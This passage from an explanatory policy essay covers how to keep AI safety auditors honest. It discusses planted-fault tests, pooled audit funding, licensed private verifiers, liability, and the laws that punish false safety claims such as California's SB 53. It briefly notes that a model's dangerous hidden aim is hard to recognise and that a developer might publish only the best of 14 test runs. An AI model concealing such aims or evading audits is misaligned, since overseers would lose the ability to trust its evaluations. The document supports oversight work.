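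A second firm can easily repeat the audit of a refusal test by sending similar requests to the same version of the agent, but a judgement such as "this model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe" is not a measurement it can repeat. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that could help, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could give auditors a model with a hidden flaw, or ask a developer to leave a few false entries in its records. An auditor who misses most of the planted faults will probably miss real ones too. But the planted faults would have to resemble real ones, and nobody knows exactly what a dangerous hidden aim looks like.

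The factories cleaned up partly because the regulator acted on readings that showed high pollution. If honest AI audits have no consequences, better auditors will make the reports more accurate but won't make the systems safer.

### Ways to keep auditors honest

California can remove an auditor from its registry, but several other arrangements could work alongside that power:

| Arrangement | How it discourages false reports | Main weakness |
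|---|---|---|
| Removal from a registry | The auditor loses its business | The state may hesitate if few qualified auditors remain |
| An overseer of auditors | Inspectors re-examine audits and can fine the firms | The overseer needs experts and access of its own |
| Pooled funding | Developers can't reward a lenient auditor | Developers may still control the fund or the access |
| Liability for auditors | Victims can recover losses from the auditor | A small firm can't pay for a disaster |
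| Licensed private regulators | The government withdraws the licence if results are bad | Bad results may appear too late |

Scholl's discussion of accountancy shows how hard it can be to remove an auditor. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost its customers after the scandal, but governments have since avoided destroying other large firms because few are left. An auditor of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of just $745,000. If California had only two auditors able to examine the largest developers, removing one would leave the other with no competitor.

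After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that oversees auditors in the United States. According to Duflo and colleagues, the board decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. Three former heads of the SEC also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. The board made auditors easier to punish, but companies continued to choose and pay them.

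Pooled funding would stop developers from paying their assessors directly. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each large developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At 2025 spending levels, that would be roughly $10–50 million a year per company, enough for 10 to 50 moderate audits at $1 million each. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and replace any assessor that had worked with the same company for too long. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

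Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment. A developer gives up little by supporting it, because all its large rivals would pay too. But Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. If developers could also choose the fund's directors, they would regain much of the influence the fund was supposed to remove.

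Liability works best when mistakes come to light fairly soon and the auditor can afford to pay for them. Suppose leniency earns an auditor an extra $1 million a year, with a 1% chance each year that a disaster exposes it. The auditor would have to expect damages above $100 million for honesty to pay better. That is more than the roughly $71 million METR recently raised, and a bankrupt firm pays only what it has. Requiring auditors to carry insurance would help, because insurers would have a reason to check their work. But it would also make audits more expensive, and auditors might respond by writing conclusions too vague to prove wrong.

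### The argument over private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, of Anthropic, have proposed that the government set the results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of harm, and license private regulators to find ways of achieving them. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, has promoted a similar scheme in which developers could choose to be checked by licensed verification organisations, and those that passed would get some protection from lawsuits. Scholl points out that Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could impose meaningful penalties, while Fathom's verifiers could do little except refuse certification, and would lose a client by doing so.

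This approach is attractive because private organisations could compete to develop better safety tests, and officials would not need to understand every technical detail. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that separating the two jobs would "insulate the facts" from political decisions. Scholl doubts this, noting that the evidence for vaccines has not kept vaccines out of politics.

Scholl mainly objects that developers would choose the quickest and cheapest verifier that met the minimum standard, as banks chose rating agencies. Buyers often correct this problem in other markets, because the owner of a building, for example, doesn't want it to burn down. But a company buying an AI system may prefer a verifier that interferes less, since strangers would bear much of the harm if the system failed.

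Under the proponents' safeguard, a verifier would lose its licence if its clients didn't achieve the results the government had set. This works well when bad results are common, as with road accidents, but poorly when they are rare. Suppose developers with a lenient verifier cause a disaster once in 100 years on average, and those with a strict one once in 1,000 years. After ten years, the lenient verifier would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record. The government would have to judge verifiers on something more frequent, such as smaller incidents or planted faults.

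Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for lenient verifiers, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to make the scheme innovative. The second year in Gujarat partly answers this objection. Factories couldn't choose their auditors, but the auditors still competed because the most accurate ones earned 50% more than the least accurate. A government could similarly assign verifiers at random and give more work to those that caught the most planted faults. Verifiers would then compete to satisfy the government, so the scheme would depend on how well the government measured accuracy.

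California's new law for verification organisations leaves out random assignment, so developers can still choose a lenient organisation. They gain less by doing so, because the law also leaves out the strong legal protection that was in its early drafts.

More than one evaluator could also examine the same developer. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the researchers who signed the autumn letter on independence want companies to give several groups the same access their own safety staff have. A rival could then publish what a lenient evaluator had left out. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge them.

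### Who can act on a false safety statement

Several authorities can already punish a developer for lying about safety, although their powers cover different statements:

| Law | Statements it covers | Who can act | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, or about following the company's own framework | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
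| Consumer-protection law | Misleading claims to customers | State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission | Court orders and, in some cases, refunds or penalties |
| Securities law | False claims that matter to investors | The SEC, federal prosecutors and shareholders | Damages, fines or prison |
| EU AI Act | Misleading answers to the authorities' requests | National authorities | Up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide sales, usually whichever is higher |

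SB 53 excuses a statement that a company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, but it requires the attorney general to show what the company knew or should have known. The law also wouldn't cover every exaggeration about the coding agent, because refusing ordinary malware requests has little to do with catastrophic risk. Its penalty is small for the companies it covers. If the state catches one false statement in ten, the expected fine is at most $100,000 per statement, a tenth of the price of a moderate audit.

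Consumer-protection law is broader. In May 2026 California's attorney general used it against the genetic testing company 23andMe, alleging in *People v. Chrome Holding Co. et al* (2026) that the company misled consumers for years and failed to take obvious steps to protect their data. The state could bring a similar case over false claims about an AI system's safeguards.

Texas has already acted against an AI developer over a claim similar to the coding agent's. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI system that summarises patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. In September 2024 the state's attorney general announced that an investigation had found the company's figures probably inaccurate and possibly deceptive to hospitals. The company denied wrongdoing and settled without a fine, agreeing to explain how it defined and calculated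 such figures. Supporting a limit that low takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, so a hospital could have started by asking how many summaries the company had checked.

Later that year the Federal Trade Commission accused IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, of claiming without evidence that its product had no racial or gender bias. The commission also alleged that the company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, rather than the millions of faces it had advertised. IntelliVision settled and agreed not to make such claims without proper testing.

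Federal rules against investment fraud also apply to private companies and their executives, as the law firm Cooley's *How founders and private companies can mitigate risks of a government investigation* (2025) warns. But the criminal cases involving AI companies have often concerned money rather than safety. *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Start-Up SKAEL Charged*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes an indictment that accuses a founder of raising over $40 million while misrepresenting the company's revenue. In a later investigation of Builder.ai, an AI start-up that went bankrupt in 2025, investigators demanded a former finance chief's communications with the company's auditor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* (2025). An auditor's emails could be equally useful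 in a case about safety, because they might show that the company knew about a problem before it published a reassuring report.

Shareholders can sue without waiting for the government. Law360's *AI Governance Tips For Avoiding Securities Suits* points to a class action against the lending platform Upstart as a sign that shareholders are examining companies' statements about AI more closely. These suits compensate investors for losses, so they are most likely when a false statement has affected the share price. A developer could mislead the public about a danger without causing investors any loss.

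The hospital can make its case easier to prove by asking its questions in writing. DeepDelver advises customers with doubts to do this and to refuse to settle them by phone. If the hospital asks how many times the developer ran the refusal test, and the developer writes "once" when it ran the test 14 times, the developer has made a false statement instead of only omitting the other runs. The hospital could sue over that statement, particularly if the contract includes it.

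A buyer that doesn't question the evidence it receives may also be at fault. Mondaq warns that trustees of American employee benefit plans have a legal duty to act prudently, and that collecting a SOC 2 report without evaluating it may not satisfy that duty.

An employee is often the first to know about false evidence. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report certain dangers or breaches of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. An engineer outside that group who discovers the 13 unreported tests would have to rely mainly on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Publishing only the best of 14 runs may not be illegal unless the company has told someone there was only one.
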